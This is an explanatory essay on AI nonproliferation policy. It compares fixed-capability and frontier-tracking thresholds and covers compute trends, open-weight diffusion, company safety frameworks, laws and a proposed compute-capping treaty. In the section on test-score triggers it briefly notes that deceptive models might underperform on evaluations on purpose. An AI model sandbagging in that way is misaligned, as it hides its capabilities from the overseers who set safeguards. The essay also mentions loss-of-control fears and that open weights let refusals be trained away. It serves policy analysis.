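# Fixed dangerous-capability thresholds and frontier-tracking thresholds in AI nonproliferation

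## What are fixed-capability thresholds and frontier-tracking thresholds?

Nonproliferation policy aims to keep a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors. The term comes from nuclear arms control, and researchers now apply it to AI capabilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Any such policy needs a threshold that separates the AI models it restricts from those it doesn't. A fixed-capability threshold is set at a particular level of dangerous ability and stays there however far the best systems advance. A frontier-tracking threshold is set at a set distance from the most advanced systems, so it moves as they improve. The two can cover the same models when a government adopts them, because a newly dangerous ability usually appears first in the most advanced models, but after a year or two they cover quite different ones.

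### The basic terms

Here, the frontier means the most capable models in existence at a given date, whether or not the public can use them. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) concludes that the field has no agreed definition. The definitions it collects are based on capability relative to today's best models, capability combined with severe risk, or the amount of computing used in training.

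Training adjusts a model's weights (also called parameters), the very large set of numbers that determines what the model does. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would take about a year to perform 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs in AI regulation.

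Developers begin with pre-training, one long run over an enormous body of data. Post-training is further training of the resulting base model, for instance on human ratings of its answers or on examples of one kind of task. It has usually taken little compute. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, uses around 1% of pre-training compute, while the gain from all such enhancements together can equal the gain from 5 to 20 times more pre-training. Since then, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and the computing power a model uses while answering have both grown in relative importance, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

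A developer can keep a finished model closed, so that outsiders can use it only through the developer's own service, or publish its weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and post-train it further. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call this kind of release irreversible because the developer gives up any control over later use. People who download the weights also avoid the cost of training the model from scratch. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run.

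### Toner's two targets

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, drew the distinction in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to a paper in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed to keep AI that terrorists could misuse out of their hands indefinitely, by tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building safeguards into the models. Toner accepted most of their premises, including that a single attack could be catastrophic, but objected on grounds of cost. The price of training the world's best model keeps rising, while the price of matching a given level of performance falls steeply once a developer has reached it.

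Policy can target either the frontier or a fixed level of capability. Someone who wants to know how fast the field is moving towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work) has a frontier target, and can concentrate on the few largest and most expensive systems. Someone who worries that a model could help a novice hack the US power grid or make smallpox in a garage has a fixed-capability target, and for that person, in Toner's words, "you're in for a bad time". The novice doesn't need the best current model, because the best model from two years ago will do if it was good enough then.

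She compares AI to a world in which weapon designers need less uranium, and less enrichment, each year to make a bomb. Inspectors could at first watch a few large plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. By her account, AI develops this way, though nuclear technology did not. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. She concludes that governments should treat the delay before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", or time to build defences, and should not expect to hold the capability back for good.

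The essay is more about aims than legal drafting, and Toner leaves open exactly where a regulator would draw either type of line. Drawing one requires additional tools.

### What a threshold consists of

Heim and Koessler break the design of a rule into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, at what value of the metric the risk begins, and what developers above that value must do. Here these questions can be reduced to the harm the rule targets, the measure that triggers it, and the requirement that then applies. Fixed-capability and frontier-tracking thresholds differ in the trigger, and whether a given trigger makes sense depends on the harm.

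Regulators can choose from roughly three kinds of trigger. Training compute is the easiest to use because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design.

A test score is more closely tied to the harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reports results from "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network that has 32 sequential steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The leading US models completed 28.5 steps on average, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed 17. A regulator could set a fixed-capability threshold at 20 steps. But developers can run such tests only once training is under way, and a low score does not prove that a model lacks the ability. Heim and Koessler warn that companies, or deceptive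 models, might underperform on purpose.

The remaining kind of trigger is distance from the leader in compute, score or time. The UK's AI Security Institute measured such a distance in 2026, placing the best open-weight model it had tested 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in hacking. To apply a distance rule, a regulator must know where the leader stands, and leaders do not always publish that. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that the exact training compute of most frontier models is often proprietary.

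Requirements range from notifying the government, through testing and security measures, to an outright ban. Heim and Koessler advise reserving heavier requirements for better triggers. Compute is a crude proxy for risk because it correlates only imperfectly with performance, as does performance with capability and capability with risk. They would therefore use compute to trigger reporting and closer examination, and capability tests to decide which costly protections a developer must adopt. In a talk on security commitments, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, the policy lead of a nonprofit that builds dangerous-capability tests says one purpose of the tests is to set thresholds that trigger information-security requirements.

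### Why 10^26 FLOP is neither design

A rule that covers every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is fixed in the sense that the number stays the same, but the level of capability that number corresponds to changes over time.

Pilz and colleagues write the relation as p = f(b), where b is the compute a developer uses, p is the performance of the resulting model, and f is the state of the art in training methods. As researchers improve their methods, f rises and the same b yields a higher p. A fixed-capability threshold holds p constant. A fixed compute threshold, which holds b constant, can be set to match it in a given year, but the two diverge as methods improve.

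Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous level of capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, that level will take about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after; if it falls sixtyfold, the same level will take under 2 × 10^24 within a year. At either rate, developers could build the dangerous model while staying well below an unchanged compute threshold.

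Over time, a fixed compute threshold misses more models that have a given dangerous ability and covers more models that are far behind the frontier. Heim and Koessler found that, as of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold at that level was then beyond the frontier. Epoch AI now puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. It also models "frontier-connected thresholds", which cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and for these the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 models a year.

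Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), considers hard-coded compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that a first filter can be crude and that regulators can revise the number. Their reply seems right but incomplete, because regulators still have to decide how to revise it. If they lower the threshold at the pace of algorithmic progress, it is in effect a fixed-capability threshold and will eventually cover start-ups and university groups. If they tie it to the largest training run, say at a tenth of that run's compute, it is a frontier-tracking threshold. The EU's AI Act leaves this choice open. It defines its most heavily regulated models by comparison with "the most advanced" ones, which Heim and Koessler read as a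 moving set, but it presumes that a model belongs in this category above a fixed 10^25 FLOP.

Heim and Koessler point out that holding capability constant does not hold risk constant, which weakens the case for treating the fixed-capability threshold as the natural one. If society gets better at dealing with attacks, a model of a given ability does less harm, so the right threshold might fall more slowly than algorithms improve, or even rise.

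### One model against three lines

Heron is an imaginary open-weight model whose developer used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training. Three rules are in force. The first covers models above 10^26 FLOP. The second covers models within a factor of ten of the largest run, which by Epoch AI's figure means models above 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The third covers models that complete an average of at least 20 steps of the 32-step network attack.

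The developer tests Heron before release and it averages 15 steps. On that day only the frontier-tracking rule applies to it. A month later a stranger downloads the weights and spends another 1%, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP, on post-training for hacking, after which the model averages 22 steps. It has now crossed the fixed-capability line, and copies of it are on machines that no regulator knows about. Its total training compute has gone from 8 × 10^25 to 8.08 × 10^25, and the fixed compute rule still doesn't touch it. (Heim and Koessler recommend that evaluators fine-tune a model themselves when they test it, which might have caught this one before release. Had Heron been closed, its developer could also have refused the stranger's request or cut off access afterwards.)

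If the frontier grows fivefold over the next year, the largest run will use 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP and the frontier-tracking threshold will rise to 2.5 × 10^26. That threshold will no longer cover Heron, although Heron will hack as well as before. If the compute needed to train an equivalent model falls only threefold in that year, a newcomer will be able to train one with about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. After another year at the same rate, 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP will be enough, which is below the EU's threshold too. Only the test-score rule will then cover both Heron and its copies, and it will have to reach anyone with a modest budget or an internet connection.

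### Which aim calls for which line

Whether Heron's escape from the frontier-tracking rule is a failure depends on what the rule was for. Supporters of the same restriction often want it for different reasons. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Toner said there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about the goal of US export controls on AI chips. People cite at least three aims.

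Stopping misuse by small groups, such as terrorists or criminal gangs, seems to call for a fixed-capability threshold. What an attacker can do to a hospital or a water system depends on the attacker's tools and the target's defences, and hardly at all on whether a better model exists elsewhere. Toner notes the objection that the frontier does matter, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with last year's. She thinks it has some merit in some cases. Pilz and colleagues would accept it for hacking, where a stronger model could find the holes in a system before a weaker one exploits them. They would accept it much less for biology, where even a very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

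Keeping a lead over rival states depends on relative position, so it calls for a frontier-tracking threshold. Toner thinks chip export controls can realistically help with this because, although they can't prevent anyone from stacking eight processors in a basement, they can reduce the number of players able to build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. In the model of Pilz and colleagues, the efficiency gain that lets a small actor reach last year's best performance also raises the performance of the biggest spenders. A country might therefore stay ahead indefinitely but fail completely to prevent misuse, as every capability it once considered dangerous spreads to individuals.

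Preventing loss of control, in which advanced AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop them, is harder to classify. Toner excludes loss of control from her argument because societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than people. She also suspects that some advocates of nonproliferation talk about terrorists because AI takeover sounds "wacky", and so seem to defend a permanent regime when they want a short delay.

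A frontier-tracking threshold suits the worry that the newest systems are the least understood. Heim and Koessler argue for covering models beyond the current frontier because these may have unprecedented abilities that are hard to predict. Some recent proposals also focus on the newest systems. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

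Barnett instead treats dangerous capability as a level that nobody may reach. His "catastrophically dangerous" systems include those that could directly cause a catastrophe, those that could help build a system that would, and those that someone could modify into either. Since nobody can verify that a state has deleted every copy of a finished model, he wants governments to be able to prevent the training itself. At first, watching the frontier would be enough, because the first model to reach the forbidden level will almost certainly be a frontier model. Later, smaller training runs will be able to reach the same level, and a state that watched only the largest runs would miss them. Barnett's proposed regime therefore sets a compute limit, expects governments to lower it as training methods improve, and restricts the research that improves those methods. In the notation of Pilz and colleagues,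 he wants governments to be able to slow the rise of f.

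## Why does a fixed level of capability get cheaper to reach?

Better training methods make every fixed level of capability cheaper to reach, which is why Barnett wants governments to slow the rise of f. Cheaper chips have the same effect, so Pilz and colleagues model both. In their model, hardware price performance determines how many operations an investment buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how well an AI model performs with those operations. The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better image-recognition algorithms halved the compute needed for a set accuracy about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

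### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues derive two consequences of the same improvement. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys more performance each year.

They illustrate this with an imagined "Capability X", which a model has once its performance passes a certain level. The example involves a large investor that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a secondary actor with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with X. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to do so first, then the secondary actor, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has a much better model, perhaps with a second dangerous capability that will spread in the same way.

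As with Heron, a frontier-tracking threshold eventually stops covering models with X, while a fixed-capability threshold has to cover each new actor that reaches X.

### How long a smaller actor waits

Suppose that training a model with X first costs C, and that the cost then falls r-fold every year. After t years it is C/r^t. An actor with a budget B can afford the model once C/r^t has fallen to B, which gives

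t = ln(C/B) / ln(r).

If the first developer spent $1 billion, a developer with $10 million has one-hundredth of that budget. At r = 3, it waits ln(100)/ln(3) = 4.61/1.10, or about 4.2 years. The table gives the wait at four rates that researchers have estimated, and its last column is for someone with $10,000.

| Yearly fall in training compute needed | Budget 10 times smaller | Budget 100 times smaller | Budget 100,000 times smaller |
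|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 10.5 years |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 6.4 years |
| 16x | 10 months | 1.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 60x | 7 months | 1.1 years | 2.8 years |

A follower's wait grows only with the logarithm of the spending gap. Each tenfold difference in spending between the first developer and a follower adds 2.1 years at the slowest rate and 7 months at the fastest, so even a large spending advantage gives the first developer little extra time.

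These rates measure operations, not the price of chips. If operations per dollar double every two years, the dollar cost falls by another factor of about 1.4 a year. A 3x rate then becomes roughly 4.2x, and the developer with $10 million waits 3.2 years instead of 4.2.

### Where the rates come from

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the lowest rate. It uses over 200 evaluations, from 2012 to 2023, of how well language models predict text in standard collections such as Wikipedia articles. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a set performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8x reduction per year. The estimate covers only pre-training compute.

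The rate of 6x a year is the central estimate of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so the team combined 38 of them into one scale and placed 179 models on it. To separate the gain from more compute from the gain from better methods, the team compared models within generations of Meta's Llama, which share a training recipe but differ in size. Capability there rose by 0.168 units for each unit of log compute. Among frontier models, the part of capability that compute did not explain rose by 0.297 units a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

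That calculation depends heavily on 12 Llama models. Llama 2 alone would give 4x a year and Llama 3.1 alone 20x, and the full range runs from 1x (no progress) to 50x. The team assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs because it lacked the data to check.

The 16x and 60x rates both come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), a post from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher separates progress at the frontier from "catch-up", which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that score with less compute than any before them. The median slope was a 16x reduction in compute per year. An average that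 gave more weight to the scores with better data was 57x, which Scher rounds to 60x.

A few models can skew the method's results. One capability level gave a rate of about 30,000x a year, partly because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week after xAI's Grok 3 with much less compute. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the average dropped to 44x and the median hardly moved. A critic in the comments also argued that developers increasingly train towards the benchmarks, and that newer models do well partly by computing for longer when they answer, which moves compute out of training without eliminating it. Scher's overall guess is 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. Scher's and the critic's forecasts for the following year were closer than the headline suggests, implying falls of 20-fold and about 13-fold.

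Much of the spread between 3x and 60x comes from differences in what people measure. The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues excludes post-training, which has improved quickly since. The 2025 paper excludes models that learned from another model's outputs, because it was meant to relate a model's capability to the compute used in that model's final training run. Scher includes them, arguing that developers will use existing models to train new ones.

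For a fixed-capability threshold, the catch-up rate is the relevant measure, because an attacker gains the same ability however the developer achieved it. But that rate depends partly on how freely developers can learn from the leaders' models, so it would probably fall if the leaders restricted access. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares all these estimates, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. At 10x a year, a 100-fold budget gap closes in two years and a 10-fold gap in one.

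### Do small actors get the same rate?

The formula uses one r for everybody. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The earlier 2024 estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. The team trained small models, removing one innovation at a time to measure how much compute each had saved. Combining their results with estimates from other studies, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

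Most of the remainder came from innovations that help more as training runs grow. The largest was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Epoch AI interprets the experiments as showing that a transformer needs 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM to reach the same result at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16.

If small-scale efficiency improved less than 100-fold in 11 years, an actor working at that scale with a budget 100 times too small would have had to wait more than 11 years. The table therefore probably understates how long individuals would have to wait before they could train such a model themselves. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay, provides a check from outside the laboratory. It reports that a project called nanochat matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at 1/600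 of the cost. Over the six to seven years between them, the cost fell by a factor of 2.5 to 2.9 a year, including the effect of cheaper chips.

It is uncertain how far this applies to dangerous models. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at or below about 10^18 FLOP, millions of times less compute than a modern training run, and did not test better data or post-training. A company with a tenth of the leader's budget still trains at a scale where the large gains appear. The evidence therefore gives much more reason to expect slower progress for hobbyists than for second-tier companies.

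Secrecy also slows followers. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023, so new methods now spread through leaks, job moves and independent rediscovery. Developers of open-weight models partly offset this by publishing their methods. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes the training stages in order, from training on a corpus of 27 trillion tokens (fragments of text), through a middle phase on long documents, to several rounds of post-training.

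Budgets also change, although the basic model holds them constant. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than everyone else, which makes C/B larger and so lengthens the wait in the formula. The wait is longer only because a leader that spends more reaches X earlier. The date on which a follower with budget B can afford X doesn't change, since it depends only on B and on how fast costs fall. If the follower's budget also grows g-fold a year, the denominator becomes ln(r) + ln(g) and the wait shortens.

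C can also be small to begin with. Performance improves smoothly, but a capability can appear abruptly, so nobody knows the cost of X until some model has it. Specialised models can need little compute from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could contribute to bioweapons, and for these the queue of actors in the Capability X story might be very short.

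### Ways round the cost curve

Everything so far assumes that each actor trains its own model from scratch. Pilz and colleagues list this as a simplification. It is the most important one because actors can obtain a capability in several ways without paying for all the training behind it.

The first reason is post-training, which can improve a model without new pre-training. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), states that the model has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that "every gain comes from post-training". Scores on tests of exploiting software flaws more than doubled, and Z.ai writes that hacking ability grew faster than it had expected as it scaled up post-training. The score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of long tasks on a computer's command line, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. These are the company's own figures, some of them from its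 own tests.

For this step, Z.ai used dozens of times more long-task training environments than before and a very long training period, according to ChinaZ's *智谱发布 GLM-5.3，自称编程的开源模型*, a Chinese trade report. Pre-training, however, was already done. A rough rule puts pre-training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that about 40 billion of the model's 744 billion parameters are active at a time. If its base model learned from a corpus as large as GLM-5's, 27 trillion tokens, the rule gives about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The corpus size is a guess and the estimate excludes post-training, but it would put the base model under the EU's 10^25 line.

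Once a base model is open-weight, outsiders can post-train it too, and C in the formula shrinks to the cost of the post-training. If that is a tenth of the cost of training the whole model, the developer with $10 million faces a tenfold gap instead of a hundredfold one, and at 3x a year waits 2.1 years instead of 4.2. If it is a hundredth, near Heim and Koessler's estimate for ordinary fine-tuning, there is no wait. It is unknown how fast post-training is getting cheaper because, as Epoch AI points out, developers publish too little about the compute they use for it.

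A developer can also train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which researchers call distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the compute used to train the larger model. Usually people count only the smaller model's compute, so a distilled model can have a hazardous ability despite a very low official training-compute figure, which is a problem for any compute threshold. Distillation makes it cheaper to reach a level that somebody has already reached, but according to Epoch AI it doesn't let a developer go beyond what the larger model could do. It also requires access to the stronger model's outputs, which the owner of a closed model can limit. A capability that no outsider has been able to query is harder to copy this way, though the news that someone has achieved it may still encourage others to try.

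Someone may also steal the weights. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A successful thief, however small its budget, avoids the training cost and can then keep the model secret or pass it on.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get the model's capabilities for the cost of running it, without paying to train it. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about two weeks after launch, and said it had used that time to evaluate the model's safety and strengthen its safeguards.

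### Does running a model get cheaper too?

Running a model at a fixed level of capability also gets cheaper, though less smoothly than training one. Scher finds that the price per token at a given benchmark score fell by a median of 37x a year. This overstates the savings, because newer models often produce many more tokens to answer the same question. Scher compares two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute and outperformed it, yet cost more to run because it used so many more tokens. Scher cites an analysis that adjusts for the number of tokens and finds that the price of a given level of performance falls 5x to 10x a year. Counting only open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware leaves a fall of about 3x a year.

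Individuals may still be unable to run a newly published model on their own computers. GLM-5.3's official weights take up one byte per parameter, so loading it needs roughly 744 gigabytes of memory, many times what a gaming computer has. IlSoftware.it notes that even compressed versions need substantial hardware. But an attacker can rent that hardware by the hour for a small fraction of a training budget. Scher mentions a study in which a language model developed working exploits for about $24 each. Scher's critic replied that running costs do matter for the hardest tasks that models can now do, which seems right. High running costs limit how many attacks a small group can attempt and for how long, and they give a government some chance of noticing a customer who rents a lot of computing power, though they do little to stop someone who needs only one success.

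### The first willing publisher

When developers can publish their models, individuals can get a capability as soon as any one developer is both able to build a model with it and willing to publish that model, regardless of the individuals' own budgets. If developer i becomes able to build the model at time a_i and is willing to publish such a model from time w_i (never, for some), the capability becomes public at the smallest value of max(a_i, w_i) across all developers.

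Suppose the leading developer reaches X and never publishes its models, while two others, with a quarter and a twentieth of its budget, publish all of theirs. If the cost of reaching X falls 6x a year, the second developer reaches it ln(4)/ln(6) years, or nine months, after the leader, and the third after 20 months. X is therefore public at nine months, and a person with $10,000, who by the table would have had to wait 6.4 years to train such a model, can download one instead. The UK AI Security Institute measured a shorter gap in hacking, 4 to 7 months. If costs fall 10x a year and followers use no shortcut, that gap corresponds to a budget only two to four times smaller than the leader's.

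Restraint delays the publication of X only if it comes from the developer next in line to publish. If the second developer doesn't publish, the date moves back 11 months, to month 20, when the third is ready. To delay it further, someone would have to persuade the third developer not to publish, or prevent it from publishing, and then do the same with the fourth. The number of developers who can build X also grows every year.

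## How would a regime keep every actor below a fixed level?

Persuading individual developers not to publish gets harder as more of them reach the level, so proposals to hold back a dangerous ability permanently also call for controls on chips, model weights and users. The fullest proposal is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper Toner was answering.

Even this proposal would keep only some actors below the level. For great powers, the paper relies on deterrence. The US and China would each expect the other to sabotage any AI project that threatened to make one of them dominant. The paper applies nonproliferation to "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Their intentions are harder to predict, so the paper proposes to limit what they can do. The scheme would let both superpowers own a model able to design a pathogen but would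 deny one to terrorist groups.

### The three pillars

Compute security covers AI chips from their first sale onwards. A seller would need a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Enforcement officers would visit data centres to check the chips against the declared inventory and confirm that owners had scrapped the chips they reported as obsolete. Governments could also require firmware that lets a chip use signal delays to estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. The chip would shut down if it was in the wrong country or if its owner failed to renew its authorisation. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

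Information security protects model weights and unpublished research inside AI companies. It is meant to stop well-resourced terrorists and employees who might leak weights out of conviction. The paper considers security that could keep out a superpower implausible, partly because it would require removing foreign staff, and Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies. It argues that publishing weights may be far more dangerous than Chinese espionage, since published weights also reach terrorists. It therefore suggests an international ban on releasing the weights of models above certain capability levels, such as that of an expert virologist.

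AI security applies to the people who use a closed model. Developers would train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities, so that a working virologist could get access denied to a new anonymous account. Governments would test these safeguards, and developers would be partly liable for catastrophic misuse.

This last pillar fails once the weights are public, because anyone who has them can train the refusals away and use the model without an account that could be checked. Pan and Cheng (2025) drew this conclusion in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model that people could run on local hardware. They argue that controls modelled on nuclear safeguards no longer suffice, and propose taxing AI products according to how much they could contribute to weapons of mass destruction.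 Such a tax would give developers a reason to restrict their most dangerous models, but a developer that was willing to pay it or not subject to it could still publish the weights.

Compute security is the only pillar that affects an actor who trains a model independently. The paper justifies it by comparing chips to the enriched uranium in a bomb, because compute and benchmark performance correlate at over 95%. The correlation suggests that, with the methods of a given period, more chips produce a better model. It is not evidence that a particular ability will keep needing the same number of chips, and the falling cost of training means it won't.

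### Who decides what counts as dangerous?

"Expert-level virologist" is too vague for an official to apply. The most detailed definitions in use come from the companies themselves.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

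Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two comparable thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers models that significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers models that can replace the scarce specialists, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse.

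OpenAI and Anthropic both measure the help a model gives against a fixed baseline, so their levels are fixed-capability thresholds. OpenAI's baseline for High capability in biology is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's example for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If the baseline were whatever people could already download, each new open-weight release would raise it, and a model would stop counting as dangerous once an equally capable one was public.

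A company whose model crosses a threshold must protect that model. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards before release and tighter security during development. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, and its stated policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. At CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain protections that include automated filters, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for finding ways around the safeguards, and measures against theft of the weights. At CB-2, it extends protections at least as strong to more kinds of use and gives policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

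OpenAI has already had to apply its upper level, Critical. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a coming model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out OpenAI's response, which was to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment in its own training. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating of the model, GPT-6 Astra, in "Path to Astra" (September 2026) and began a limited release the same month, but none of these steps constrained any other developer.

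Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to the industry-wide measures by itself. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

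Legislators can bind more than one company, but so far they have mostly used compute as the trigger. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. California's SB 53 requires developers of models above 10^26 FLOP to publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 FLOP.

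None of these laws forbids building a model with a particular dangerous ability. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, but that would not delete copies people had already downloaded.

### A treaty that caps training compute

A draft treaty by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would forbid everyone, including superpowers, to exceed a limit on compute. It aims to prevent AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The team would rather limit capability directly, but chose compute because nobody can confidently predict capability before training.

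The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval. For models that predate the treaty, it would ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The US and China would run the regime and press other countries to join. The enforcement measures in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) range from sanctions to, as a last resort, targeted military strikes on facilities that are developing superintelligence.

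The cap is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and would already have been illegal. The cap and the chip limit reinforce each other. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they reach 10^22 FLOP in a week but would need two years of continuous running to reach 10^24. Someone training in secret on unmonitored chips would therefore make very slow progress.

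Better training methods weaken that protection. Scher and colleagues use a 3x yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, and point out that the largest cluster a government can safely leave unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. The table repeats the calculation for 10x (Epoch AI's best guess) and 20x (Scher's own guess in the post on catch-up progress).

| Years after the treaty starts | Limit at 3x a year | Limit at 10x a year | Limit at 20x a year |
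|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 H100s | 16 H100s | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.0016 | 0.0001 |

MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so most consumer machines have roughly 0.1 to 0.3 of an H100's capacity. At 3x a year, the limit falls to that range in the fourth year, and at either faster rate it does so in the second. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

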